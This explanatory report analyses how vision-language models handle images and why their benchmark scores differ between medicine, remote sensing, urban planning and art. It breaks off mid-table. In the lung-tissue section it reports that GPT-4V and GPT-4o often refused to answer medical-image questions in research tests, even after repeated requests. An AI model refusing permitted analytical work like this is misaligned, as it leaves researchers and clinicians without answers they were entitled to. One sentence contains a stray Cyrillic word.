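# Where vision-language models fall short in medicine, remote sensing, urban planning and art

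## How vision-language models read images and how their scores are split by domain

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Claude, GPT and Gemini are VLMs, as are models whose weights anyone can download, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. People use the same model on holiday photographs, chest X-rays, satellite images, zoning maps and paintings, and its accuracy can vary widely between these domains (fields with their own kinds of image and expertise). *MME-RealWorld* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 72% of perception questions about text in photographs and 26% of those about remote-sensing images, which show the ground from satellites and aircraft.

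These gaps have several possible explanations. Weighing them requires some knowledge of how an image is processed before it reaches the language model and how benchmark scores are calculated for each domain.

### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model works on tokens, which in text are words or parts of words, each represented by a long list of numbers. A VLM has to convert images into the same form. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Google's open model Gemma 3, which uses a simple method. The software cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into square patches of 14 × 14 pixels, 64 along each side and 4,096 in all. A vision encoder, a separate neural network of about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a list of numbers. The model then averages the lists within each block of 4 × 4 neighbouring patches, a step called pooling,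 which leaves 16 × 16 = 256 visual tokens. A last layer converts these lists to the length that the language model uses, and the visual tokens enter the prompt alongside the words of the question.

Each of Gemma 3's visual tokens therefore stands for 56 × 56 pixels. This is a rough measure of detail rather than a hard limit, since the encoder lets every patch exchange information with every other. Models differ a lot in how many pixels each token covers. Qwen3-VL merges only 2 × 2 neighbouring features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *VTCBench* (2025) gives the number of tokens, with 16-pixel patches, as height × width / (16 × 16 × 4), so an 896 × 896 image becomes 784 tokens, compared with 256 in Gemma 3. More tokens require more computation. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the same trade-off for patch size, with smaller patches giving finer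 detail but a longer sequence to process.

The differences grow when the image is large. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, pads every image to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels, which always gives 576 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Its successor, LLaVA-NeXT, cuts the image into as many as four tiles, encodes each one separately, and adds a shrunken overview of the whole image to preserve the layout. *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) gives 576 tokens for each tile and for the overview, so the total is at most 2,880. Qwen3-VL accepts images at their native resolution, and the number of tokens grows with the image's area.

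Tiling alone does not preserve small details, because systems often shrink the image first. In an example from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, its system reduces an image of 10,000 × 20,000 pixels to 1,024 × 2,048 before cutting it into eight tiles, so each side loses about nine tenths of its pixels.

### What remains of a car

The remote-sensing images in *MME-RealWorld* average more than 5,000 × 5,000 pixels. If each pixel in such an image covers a patch of ground 30 centimetres across, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide takes up 15 × 6 pixels.

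In Claude, one visual token covers a patch of 28 × 28 pixels. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, models from Claude 4.7 onwards accept at most 4,784 tokens per image and 2,576 pixels along the longer side. For a square image, the token limit is the stricter of the two, and the largest grid that fits is 69 × 69 patches, or 4,761 tokens. The image therefore shrinks to 69 × 28 = 1,932 pixels a side, which is also what the resizing code in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* returns. The car is now about 6 pixels long and 2 wide, and covers about 13 pixels instead of the original 90. One token covers a square of ground 22 metres on a side, enough for more than a dozen parked cars.

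OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches and lets the user choose the setting. At "high", GPT-6 Astra allows 2,500 patches per image. At "original", the default, it keeps images of up to 30,000 patches at full size.

| Model and setting | Side of the image after resizing | Length of the car | Patches | Ground per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Claude models | 1,092 px | 3.3 px | 1,521 | 38 m |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,932 px | 5.8 px | 4,761 | 22 m |
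| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1,600 px | 4.8 px | 2,500 | 30 m |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 5,000 px | 15 px | 24,649 | 10 m |

Gemini has a budget of about 1,120 tokens per image by default and 2,240 at the highest setting, according to Google's *Media resolution*. Spread evenly over the same satellite image, the default would give about one token every 45 metres. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* shows that GPT-5.6 rejects a somewhat larger image, of 6,000 × 6,000 pixels, at full size because it would need 35,344 patches.

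Shrinking an image may obscure a lesion less than a car. If a chest X-ray measures 3,000 × 3,000 pixels and a nodule in it is 35 pixels across, the nodule keeps about 23 pixels in a current Claude model. Shrinking alone would be unlikely to explain a wrong diagnosis. Scans of microscope slides, however, can be tens of thousands of pixels a side. Anthropic accepts no more than 8,000, so the user has to crop or shrink the scan before sending it.

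Models that can run code can get around the limit by cropping the original file and opening the crop. In *VIALS-AA* (2026), a scientific-image test by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra enlarged a small picture fourfold and then answered correctly. Nine crops would cover the satellite image above with every car at its full 15 pixels, but the model would then have to combine nine partial answers without counting a car at the seam twice, which is hard. When Zhang and colleagues tried a crude version in *MME-RealWorld*, asking about each piece separately and taking a majority vote, accuracy fell markedly.

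### Scoring answers and correcting for chance

Many image benchmarks use multiple choice. In *MME-RealWorld*, the model receives an image, a question and five options, and must reply with a letter. The last option usually states that the image does not show what the question asks about. Other testers let the model reason first. In *MMMU Pro* (2026), its run of a general image exam, the company Vals AI prompts the model to think step by step and give the letter on the final line. A program then extracts the letter.

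Exact match is the usual alternative for short answers. The reply has to equal the reference, so a count of 132 gets no credit when the right number is 133. For reports and other long answers, testers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the text against a reference answer or a rubric. In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), GPT-6 Luna grades each task on about 70 weighted criteria. This allows partial credit, but the judge's mistakes affect the score.

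Scores also depend on how many attempts must be correct. In *VIALS-AA*, a task counts only if the model gets it right on all three attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Artificial Analysis gave them scores of 45% and 63% under this rule.

Chance level is the score that random guessing would earn: 25% with four options, 20% with five. It can differ between the categories of a single benchmark. For Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HRScene*, a benchmark of eight kinds of image, it was 15% for artworks and 27% for everyday photographs. The chance-corrected score removes the difference by expressing accuracy above chance as a share of the most that a model could gain:

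chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For example, a hypothetical model might score 60% on X-ray questions with two options and 52% on map questions with five. Corrected for guessing, its scores are (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 20% on the X-rays and (0.52 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 40% on the maps, so the maps have the higher corrected score despite the lower raw score.

A score can also fall below chance. On the remote-sensing questions of *MME-RealWorld*, GPT-4o mini scored 6.7%, where guessing would have earned 20%. As possible reasons, Zhang and colleagues note that the proprietary models often answered that the object was not in the image, although this was correct for at most 5% of the questions, and sometimes refused to answer. The researchers also had to compress the largest files to meet upload limits. The 6.7% therefore reflects cautious answering and file compression as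 well as perception, which means correctly identifying what is in the image, where it is, how many there are and what colour they are.

### Category breakdowns and the two averages

A category breakdown splits a benchmark score by domain, task or skill. Researchers can combine the category scores into a single number by weighting every question equally or every category equally. The two averages can differ when categories contain different numbers of questions.

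*MME-RealWorld* has 20,767 perception questions in five domains, and more than half of them concern either diagrams and tables or text in photographs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good at both and poor at remote sensing. It scored 52.9% averaged over questions, which placed it third of 29 models, and 47.7% averaged over the five domains, which placed it fifth. Both scores are correct, but the first weights each domain by how many questions the researchers wrote for it, while the second weights all domains equally.

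Scores for small categories are also noisy. Vals AI reports a standard deviation of about one percentage point for its results, which are based on roughly 1,700 questions. For a model that gets half the questions right in a category of 100, the standard deviation is five points, so a five-point gap between two domains may well be due to chance.

### The strongest models of late 2026

The best models have little room left to improve on general image exams. The usual test is MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic disciplines. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made it from an earlier exam, MMMU, by removing questions that a model could answer from the text alone, adding answer options, and creating a version with the question inside the image. In Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon lead with 89% each. Vals AI measured 90.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September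 2026 and has since stopped testing new models because scores had levelled off near the top. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, got 64% on the same set-up. Human experts scored between 76.2% and 88.6%, but they took the original MMMU, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

Results on specialised images are lower. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best score on *VIALS-AA*, 64%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 57% on the MKA benchmark, where models work from architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans. Part of the gap to 89% comes from the scoring, because *VIALS-AA* requires three correct answers in a row and MKA's headline score counts only criteria designed to be hard. The rest could reflect a real weakness, but the total scores aren't enough to tell what kind.

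### Three candidate causes

In *HRScene*, Zhang and colleagues attributed low scores on medical and research images to missing domain knowledge, and low scores on remote sensing and urban planning to difficulty with counting and small objects. They described the easiest categories, including art, as mainly requiring global understanding and reasoning. This does not establish that models are good at global reasoning, so weakness there may also contribute to low scores.

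Domain knowledge is what a trained specialist knows and an ordinary viewer does not, such as what a tumour looks like under a microscope. If a model fails because it lacks this knowledge, it should describe the visible facts correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from them. Supplying the missing facts in the prompt or training the model further on images from the domain should help, but enlarging the image should not help much. Specialists should also score much higher than lay people on the same questions.

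A wrong answer in a technical subject may come from misreading the image rather than from a lack of knowledge. One task in *VIALS-AA* asks for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot on a gel, a laboratory image in which a spot's height indicates its weight. Grok 4.7 opened 20 views of the image and answered 50–70 kilodaltons, but the correct range was 40–50. Artificial Analysis concluded that the model had probably measured from the printed label and its pointer instead of the spot, since the label sits at about 53 on the scale and the spot at about 49. A breakdown by subject would count this error in perception as a failure in science.

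The second candidate explanation is that models struggle with counting and small objects. If so, errors should increase with the number of objects, decrease as each object gets more pixels, and be as common in a crowded street photograph as in a satellite image. A patient lay person with a magnifier should do well on the same images. The two difficulties can occur separately. If a model miscounts a dozen large, clear objects, higher resolution won't help. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn in their guides that counts may be only approximate, and Anthropic adds that this applies especially to large numbers of small objects. The same guides advise against relying on the models for CT scans, so the warnings fit the first candidate as well as the second.

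Global reasoning means drawing a conclusion from the whole image or from several distant parts of it, such as whether a planned road connects two districts on opposite edges of a map. If this is where a model fails, it should answer correctly about each part on its own but make mistakes when it has to combine them. Cropping helps with small objects, but here it should have no effect or make the answers worse, because each crop removes part of the evidence.

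## A benchmark of eight kinds of image and its three explanations

*HRScene*, which Zhang and colleagues released in April 2025, tests the same 28 models on images from medicine, remote sensing, urban planning and art. Readers can use the published scores for each dataset to check the paper's explanations for the low scores.

### What the benchmark contains

Zhang and colleagues collected 7,068 images from 25 existing datasets, including microscope slides, X-rays, street scenes, scanned documents and pictures from the Hubble telescope. The images range from 1,024 × 1,024 to 35,503 × 26,627 pixels. Two further datasets consist of synthetic grids and serve a different purpose. Every question is multiple choice. Some of the original datasets had no labels or were hard to grade automatically, so ten graduate-level annotators reworked eight of them. They wrote plausible wrong options for six and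 wrote the questions and answers from scratch for the other two.

The 28 models date from 2024 and early 2025. They range from InternVL2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Qwen2-VL 72B, an open model from Alibaba, had the highest overall score, 61.9%, and the average was 49.7%. These scores are now out of date, but the same questions and categories would apply to newer models.

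On average, the models scored 61.5% on art and 60.6% on "sub-images", where one large picture combines several small ones. They scored 41.8% on remote sensing, 37.8% on urban planning, 36.6% on medicine and 36.1% on research. Zhang and colleagues suggest that medicine and research require domain knowledge, that remote sensing and urban planning involve counting and small objects, and that the easy categories rely on global understanding. They ran no experiment to test these explanations.

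### Three ways to rank the categories

The table lists the eight categories from lowest to highest raw accuracy. The last column shows the annotators' score minus the models' average.

| Category | Raw accuracy | Chance level | Chance-corrected score | Annotators | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 36.1% | 21.1% | 19.0% | 48.5% | 12.4 |
| Medical | 36.6% | 22.3% | 18.4% | 23.8% | −12.8 |
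| Urban planning | 37.8% | 21.3% | 21.1% | 55.3% | 17.4 |
| Remote sensing | 41.8% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 58.3% | 16.6 |
| Everyday photographs | 53.2% | 26.7% | 36.2% | 77.8% | 24.6 |
| Paper documents | 58.2% | 23.4% | 45.4% | 88.8% | 30.6 |
| Sub-images | 60.6% | 25.4% | 47.2% | 90.0% | 29.4 |
| Art | 61.5% | 15.3% | 54.6% | 75.3% | 13.8 |

Correcting for chance hardly changes the order. Medicine and research swap places at the bottom, and art's lead grows because its questions have more options.

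Comparing the models with people nearly reverses the ranking. The largest shortfalls are in paper documents, sub-images and everyday photographs, where raw accuracy was fairly high. Research has one of the smallest shortfalls, and in medicine the models beat the annotators by almost 13 points. The raw scores show where models most often give wrong answers, while the last column shows where a model does worse than the person it might replace, provided that the annotators resemble that person.

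Some of the shortfall comes from including weak models in the average. On paper documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 78.9%, ten points below the annotators, while InternVL2 1B scored 32.4%. The models' averages also give larger datasets more weight, while the annotators' averages count every dataset equally. Weighting both by size changes the shortfalls by about three points at most and does not change their order.

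Models can trail people by many points only where people do well, so it is also useful to compare the models' gain over chance with the annotators'. With matching weights, the models achieved 49% of the annotators' gain in urban planning, 52% in everyday photographs, 53% in paper documents, 54% in remote sensing, 56% in sub-images, 61% in research and 77% in art. Paper documents and remote sensing are 16 points apart in raw accuracy but almost equal on this measure. Much of the difference between the categories therefore seems to come from questions that were harder for everyone. Medicine has no meaningful figure because the annotators did no better than chance.

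### Who the annotators were

The human reference scores come from the graduate-level annotators, who answered 30 questions per dataset and were not medical specialists. A radiologist or pathologist would presumably have scored far higher than the annotators' 23.8%, so the models' lead in medicine is only over lay people.

A score of 23.8% is odd even for laypeople. One medical dataset has seven options per question and the other has three. The average of 1/7 and 1/3 is 23.81%, which matches the published score. The three options in the radiology set are "yes", "no" and "not specified". If "not specified" is seldom right, anyone who ignored it would get about half the questions right by guessing. The published score may therefore have been calculated by assuming random guessing instead of measured, although Zhang and colleagues do not say so.

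Human scores also vary with who answers and which questions are sampled. *Focus When Necessary* (2026), citing the benchmark's creators, reports 87% human accuracy on HR-Bench, a set of questions about details in very large photographs. The annotators of *HRScene* scored 96% on their sample. With only 30 questions, the standard deviation of a score can reach nine points, so small differences between models and annotators mean little.

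### Inside the categories

Zhang and colleagues published a version of their paper at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, with a supplement that lists every model's score on every dataset. Averaging these scores within each category, weighted by dataset size, gives the category scores in the main paper, except that the rows for Qwen2-VL 7B and 72B are swapped. The supplement's 7B row averages 43.69% on medicine, which is the main paper's score for the 72B model.

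Averaging the 28 models on each dataset gives the following picture of the five categories in dispute.

| Category | Dataset | Chance level | Models | Chance-corrected score | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Lung tissue | 14% | 17.0% | 3% | 14% |
| Medical | Radiology | 33% | 63.5% | 45% | 33% |
| Research | Grass | 20% | 25.6% | 7% | 43% |
| Research | Galaxies | 25% | 72.2% | 63% | 54% |
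| Urban planning | Driving | 20% | 33.0% | 16% | 40% |
| Urban planning | Surveillance | 20% | 32.5% | 16% | 67% |
| Urban planning | Street text | 20% | 64.7% | 56% | 68% |
| Urban planning | Crowds | 25% | 21.2% | −5% | 46% |
| Remote sensing | Small aerial images | 25% | 63.8% | 52% | 68% |
| Remote sensing | Large aerial and satellite images | 20% | 39.1% | 24% | 87% |
| Remote sensing | Geese | 22% | 24.4% | 3% | 20% |
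| Art | Museum objects | 10% | 70.6% | 67% | 76% |
| Art | Paintings | 11% | 55.6% | 50% | 57% |
| Art | Floor plans | 25% | 58.5% | 45% | 93% |

The best and worst categories are 25 points apart. The two datasets inside "research" are 47 points apart.

"Research" is mostly a test of counting. Of its 387 images, 300 show *Urochloa*, a pasture grass. The question asks for the plant's growth stage and its number of racemes, or flower clusters, with options such as "10–100" and "more than 200". The other 87 images come from the Hubble telescope. Zhang and colleagues labelled these "counting" too, but their printed examples ask whether an object is a star or an elliptical, spiral or irregular galaxy, and whether a galaxy has a distinct core. Those questions require some astronomy, and the models did well on them, scoring 18 points higher than the annotators. In this category, the models had more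 trouble with counting than with the questions that need domain knowledge, which is the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

The telescope scores are unreliable, however. Every one is a multiple of 1/27, so they evidently come from 27 questions, and a single answer changes a score by almost four points. Zhang and colleagues also attributed the success of Qwen2-VL 72B to its ability to take images at native resolution, citing as evidence its score of 80.8% on the telescope images, against 68.7% for GPT-4o. In the supplement, both models score 85.2% once the Qwen rows are put back in order.

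The four "urban planning" datasets contain views from a car, surveillance footage, shop and street signs, and photographs of crowds. They have little to do with planning and include no zoning maps or land-use plans. The first three datasets come from *MME-RealWorld*, the benchmark by a different Zhang and colleagues, so the low score here and the low scores there are based partly on the same data. The score for reading signs was good, at 64.7%, only three points below the annotators' score. The other three datasets lowered the average.

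Some of the surveillance questions are also peculiar. In one, the model has to count the people in the image, but the question includes a note that anyone standing or walking counts as a "pedestrian" and not as one of the "people". The options are 97, 88, 52, 100 and "The image does not feature the people", and the last is correct. A model could detect everyone in the picture and still get this wrong by using the ordinary meaning of "people".

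In remote sensing, the models came within five points of the annotators on aerial images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. On another set, with images averaging 5,788 × 4,536 pixels, they fell 48 points behind. Typical questions in that set are about the colour of the second ship from the top at the far right, or the number of red cars in one parking lot. Difficulty with small objects would explain the larger gap, but the two sets also differ in their questions. The третий set is about how many geese or other animals are visible, in steps of a hundred. The annotators scored 20% on it, which is below chance, so the results are weak evidence of how models differ from people.

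"Art" is also a mixture. A third of the questions concern floor plans of homes, schools, hospitals and offices, and one example in the paper is to count the doors on a plan. In the other two datasets, the model must identify the style of a painting, such as Baroque or Ukiyo-e, or the material or technique of a museum object, such as ivory or woodcut. Zhang and colleagues labelled both datasets as domain knowledge, although they attributed the high score on art to global understanding. They also wrote that the museum set requires close attention to fine detail.

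The models trailed the annotators by five points on the museum objects and by one point on the paintings. Eleven of the 28 models beat the annotators on the museum objects. On the floor plans, the models trailed by 34 points, so nearly all of the shortfall in art comes from architectural drawings. The annotators weren't art historians, so the small gaps on real artworks don't show that the models had expert knowledge.

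### The lung-tissue result

The medical average combines two very different tests. One consists of radiology questions, such as whether the windpipe lies in the middle or whether there are signs of an aortic aneurysm. The models score 63.5% on these questions, where chance is 33%, so their chance-corrected score is 45%. But if "not specified" is seldom correct, the real choice is between two options, and the corrected score falls to about 27%.

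For the lung-tissue images, the model must choose between normal tissue and two kinds of cancer, each in three grades according to how closely the tumour resembles healthy tissue. The images are only 1,600 × 1,200 pixels, so shrinking them is unlikely to be the main problem. Guessing on the 241 questions would score 14.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and 20 of the 28 models scored within two standard deviations of that. Missing domain knowledge is the obvious explanation, and this dataset supports it better than the others do. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 46.9%, which suggests that the images contain enough information for a model to do much better than chance.

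GPT-4o scored 1.24%, or three correct answers out of 241. The most likely explanation is that it gave no usable answer to most of the questions. A lack of knowledge cannot explain the score, because random guessing would get about 34 right. Picking the same option every time should also be right about one time in seven, because Zhang and colleagues sampled evenly across the categories. If GPT-4o guessed whenever it did answer, three correct answers would correspond to about 21 usable ones.

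This is an inference, and there are two ways in which it could have happened. The model may have refused. OpenAI's models often did so with medical images at the time:

- *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* describes tests in February 2024 of GPT-4V, the predecessor of GPT-4o. With up to three attempts per question, it answered 28 of 52 multiple-choice questions about tissue images. When the prompt included the patient's clinical details, it answered 47.
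- In *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics*, GPT-4 Vision Preview responded to 76% of 945 published medical cases. Anthropic's Claude 3 models and all the open models responded to every one.
- GPT-4o itself never gave an answer for 28% of the brain-scan images in *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?*, even after repeated requests. It sometimes answered an image that it had refused before. When comparing models, the researchers counted the refusals as wrong.

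These refusal rates are all far below the nine in ten that the lung-tissue score would imply. Refusal is still a plausible explanation, because the rate varied with the images and the prompt, and two of the three tests allowed several attempts. GPT-4o did not refuse medical images in general, since it scored 51.9% on the radiology questions in *HRScene*. Refusal also seems to have become less common since then. GPT-5.4 refused 2.7% of 8,460 requests about dental X-rays in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*.

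The other possibility is that GPT-4o answered in a form that the grading program could not read. The general prompt in *HRScene* requires the letter between two tags with "no redundant words", and the program accepts only an exact match. For the lung images, Zhang and colleagues wrote a special prompt with its own response format. A model that correctly named the cancer instead of giving the letter could have received no credit.

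The requested format can also change which answer a model chooses. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) asked MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, to sort images of bowel tissue into nine types. The first version of the prompt asked for the three most likely types, ranked with probabilities, and the second asked for a probability for all nine. Accuracy was 14.8 points lower with the second version on one set of images and 13.4 points lower on images from another clinical centre. The cause was a sentence in the prompt that forbade commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. Removing it raised accuracy by about 19 points.

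About 8% of the replies to the nine-type prompt were unreadable, mostly because the model assigned zero to every type. That is far too few to explain a score like GPT-4o's, and the prompt in *HRScene* asked for a chosen answer. But the experiment shows that a score on tissue images can depend heavily on wording unrelated to pathology. GPT-4o's raw replies would show what happened in its case.

Whatever the cause, GPT-4o's strange result on the lung images greatly lowered its medical score. It got 22.6% in the category, and would have got about 30% if it had guessed on those images. That would raise the average over all 28 models by only 0.3 points, so GPT-4o's result does not explain why medicine ranks near the bottom.

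### Sorting the datasets by skill

The explanations hold up differently when the datasets are grouped by what their questions require.

These models scored close to chance at counting large numbers in every domain. Their chance-corrected scores were 7% on grass, −5% on crowds and 3% on geese. Part of the result for crowds may come from how Zhang and colleagues generated options for numerical questions. They apparently picked the wrong options at random between zero and twice the correct number, which puts the correct number in the middle of the range. When the answer is 23 people riding, for example, the wrong options are 27, 35 and 44.

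If a model counts only half the riders and picks the option nearest to its count, each wrong option has an even chance of being nearer than the right one. The model is correct only when all three wrong options are further away, which happens 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. A model can therefore score below the 25% expected from guessing because it misses many people, even if it never refuses to answer. By the same calculation, a model whose count is only 10% off would be correct about 73% of the time. The low scores on crowds therefore point to large errors rather than answers off by one or two. The photographs average 27,002 × 16,152 pixels, and much of the crowd may have disappeared when the software shrank them.

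Small objects produced the largest gaps between models and people, and these gaps were not confined to remote sensing. Across all 25 datasets, the models trailed the annotators most on these four:

| Dataset | Category | Models | Annotators | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large aerial and satellite images | Remote sensing | 39% | 87% | 48 |
| Dense diagrams and tables | Paper documents | 46% | 93% | 47 |
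| HR-Bench | Everyday photographs | 52% | 96% | 44 |
| V* | Everyday photographs | 59% | 100% | 41 |

In each of them, the model must find a small detail in a large image, such as a number above a door or one cell in a financial table. Lay people with enough time did this almost perfectly. This fits the second candidate explanation well and explains why everyday photographs and documents move to the top when image types are ranked by shortfall. With the lower human score of 87% for HR-Bench, the gap would still be about 35 points.

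The need for domain knowledge predicts a dataset's difficulty less well. Zhang and colleagues labelled four datasets as needing it, and the chance-corrected scores were 67% on museum objects, 50% on paintings, 45% on radiology and 3% on lung tissue. The models may have learned a lot about art and little about grading tumours, perhaps because the web has far more captioned paintings than labelled slides of lung cancer, but the benchmark cannot test this.

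Weak global reasoning also remains a possible explanation, although Zhang and colleagues treated global reasoning as the skill behind the easy categories. The three datasets of sub-images vary widely in difficulty. In the easiest, one question asks how two groups of pictures differ, and the answer is that one shows dogs and the other cats. The models scored 78% on that dataset and the annotators 100%. On MuirBench, which includes questions about how several images relate, the models scored 53% and the annotators 84%. On MileBench, which includes video frames, the scores were 60% and 86%.

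The scores can't show whether the gap of 26 to 31 points arose because the models had trouble combining information from different places or because they couldn't see the images clearly. Zhang and colleagues put all the images for a question onto a single canvas, so each image may have lost detail when the software shrank the canvas.

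## Comparing domains with exam questions and with identical tasks

The models in *HRScene* averaged 36.6% on medicine and 61.5% on art, but the questions differed. The models had to grade tumours in lung tissue and name the styles of paintings. The gap may come from the kind of image or from the task, and the scores alone cannot separate the two when each domain has its own tasks.

An uneven mix of question types can produce a large gap between domains even when the kind of image makes no difference. Suppose a model names objects correctly 80% of the time and counts them correctly 30% of the time, in both street photographs and aerial images. If 90% of the street questions ask for names and the rest for counts, while 80% of the aerial questions ask for counts and the rest for names, the model scores 75% on street photographs and 40% on aerial images. An uneven mix can also hide a real weakness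 if the harder domain gets the easier questions.

Researchers can avoid this confound by asking the same questions in every domain. But questions that fit every kind of image tend to leave out specialist knowledge, such as how to grade a tumour, and that knowledge may be the reason a domain is hard.

### University exams in six disciplines

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests each discipline with its own questions. More than 50 university students collected them from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. After the researchers removed duplicates and the easiest questions, 11,550 remained, nearly all multiple choice. The table gives test-set accuracy for two open models, BLIP-2 and VILA1.5, and for GPT-4V.

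| Discipline | BLIP-2 | VILA1.5 | GPT-4V | Chance level | GPT-4V, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social science | 51.5% | 74.0% | 76.3% | 22.8% | 69% |
| Art and design | 49.2% | 62.1% | 65.3% | 24.1% | 54% |
| Business | 28.6% | 40.6% | 64.3% | 24.9% | 52% |
| Health and medicine | 33.7% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 25.3% | 51% |
| Science | 27.3% | 37.7% | 48.4% | 21.6% | 34% |
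| Technology and engineering | 30.4% | 39.5% | 41.7% | 24.8% | 22% |

All three models scored second highest in art and third or fourth highest in medicine. The gap between the two disciplines shrank from 15.5 points for BLIP-2 to 10.4 for VILA1.5 and 1.8 for GPT-4V. On these questions, GPT-4V, the best model of 2023, was hardly weak in medicine, and engineering was by far the hardest discipline. However, some of the medical score came from the text of the questions, since GPT-4 got 41% in medicine and 33% in art without any images.

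Yue and colleagues suggest that models do better in art and the humanities because the images are more natural and the questions need less reasoning. The disciplines differ in both respects, so the benchmark results can't separate the two explanations. The disciplines also use different types of images. Open models did fairly well on photographs and paintings, which are common in training data, while every model did badly on sheet music, chemical structures and geometric shapes, sometimes close to guessing. GPT-4V's accuracy also fell from 76% on easy questions to 31% on hard ones, a larger gap than between any two disciplines.

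Two details of the exam's set-up affect how far its scores can be compared with those in *HRScene*. When a model gave no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, the grading program picked an option at random, so a model that ignored the format would score near chance. Under this rule, GPT-4o could not have scored as low as its 1.24% on lung tissue. The human reference is also better, since three final-year students of each subject answered its questions with their textbooks at hand. But the published expert scores cover only the whole exam, so readers can't tell whether models trail people more in medicine than in art.

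Recent scores by discipline are scarce. Vals AI, for example, publishes only totals for MMMU-Pro. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) reran the original MMMU exam and still found business, science and engineering much harder than art and the humanities. It does not list medicine among the hardest disciplines.

Interfaze, an AI company, lists MMMU-Pro scores for all 30 subjects in *Multimodal understanding*, with its own models at the top. The scores call for caution because the list gives Gemini 3 Flash 68.0% on the standard version, where Vals AI measured 87.6%, and the row for Claude Sonnet 5 seems to have misaligned columns. With about 58 questions per subject, a score can also easily be off by six points. Still, the gap between music and the other arts subjects is too large to dismiss because of these problems. Gemini 3 Flash got 83% in art, 85% in art theory and 75%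 in design, but 28% in music. The five other models with plausible rows also scored at least 65% in the first three subjects and at most 43% in music.

When subjects are weighted equally, Gemini 3 Flash averages 68% in art and design and 72% in medicine. Without music, its art and design average would rise to 81%, so the ranking of the two domains depends on whether sheet music counts as art. Its scores within medicine also vary, with 85% in basic medical science and 52% in diagnostics and laboratory medicine.

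The order of the domains can also change with the exam. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean counterpart, has a harder subset on which the best open model scored 19.6%. Arts and design was one of the disciplines that were difficult for most of the open models there.

### 150 errors sorted by hand

Yue and colleagues also had expert annotators identify the causes of 150 randomly chosen wrong answers from GPT-4V. The annotators attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning. Most of the rest involved misread questions, refusals or mistakes in the benchmark.

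The annotators could read GPT-4V's explanations and see where it failed, which is more informative than a score by discipline. In one case, it mixed up the order of items that ran from left to right and top to bottom, which is a perception error. In another, it identified the double circles in a computer science diagram but lacked the knowledge that they mark an "accept state", in which the machine accepts its input.

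In the second case, the sorting depends on how the errors are defined. Yue and colleagues distinguish basic perception errors from domain-specific ones, in which the model misreads an image because it lacks expertise, and they count the domain-specific ones as missing knowledge. A radiologist who overlooks a faint fracture gives the same wrong answer as a student who has never learned what one looks like. Defining the two groups differently could move many errors from one to the other, especially for medical images.

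The sample is also small. With 150 errors, the six-point difference between perception and knowledge has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so the order of the top three causes is uncertain. Yue and colleagues did not split the causes by discipline either. If the sample had the same mix of disciplines as GPT-4V's errors on the test set, about 13 of the 150 came from art and 21 from medicine, compared with 52 from engineering. The percentages therefore mostly describe why GPT-4V failed at engineering and science. They do show that no single cause accounted for most of its errors.

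### Twenty-five tasks from one set of outlines

In *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps*, Rädsch, Mayer and colleagues (2025) instead gave every domain the same tasks. They started from existing photographs with an instance segmentation, a pixel-accurate outline of every object, labelled with what the object is.

A program can use one set of outlines to answer many questions. If a photograph has outlines of seven cows, the program can count them, work out which of two cows covers more pixels or stands further left, and check whether two of them touch. It can also alter the picture and ask about the change, for example by blurring three of four copies and asking which is sharpest, or by cutting out a square and asking which of four pieces fills the hole. Other questions need extra information. A separate model estimated how far each object was from the camera, and human annotators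 judged whether something hid an object, whether the edge of the picture cut it off and which way it faced. The annotators cost about $27 per domain.

Rädsch and colleagues tested 22 models from 2024 on 25 tasks, with 37,171 questions about 1,704 images, or roughly 22 questions per image. The seven domains were wildlife, other animals, people, vehicles, food, kitchens and street scenes from a car. Up to six people also answered each question.

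Across the seven domains, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored from 66.6% on kitchens to 78.0% on street scenes, a range of 11 points. Across the 25 tasks, it scored from 23.6% to 99.2%, a range of 76 points. For each of the six best models, the range was 10 to 13 points between domains and 66 to 76 points between tasks. Neither the tasks' different chance levels nor their greater number, which usually widens the range, comes close to explaining this difference.

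| Task | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best of the 22 models |
|---|---|---|---|
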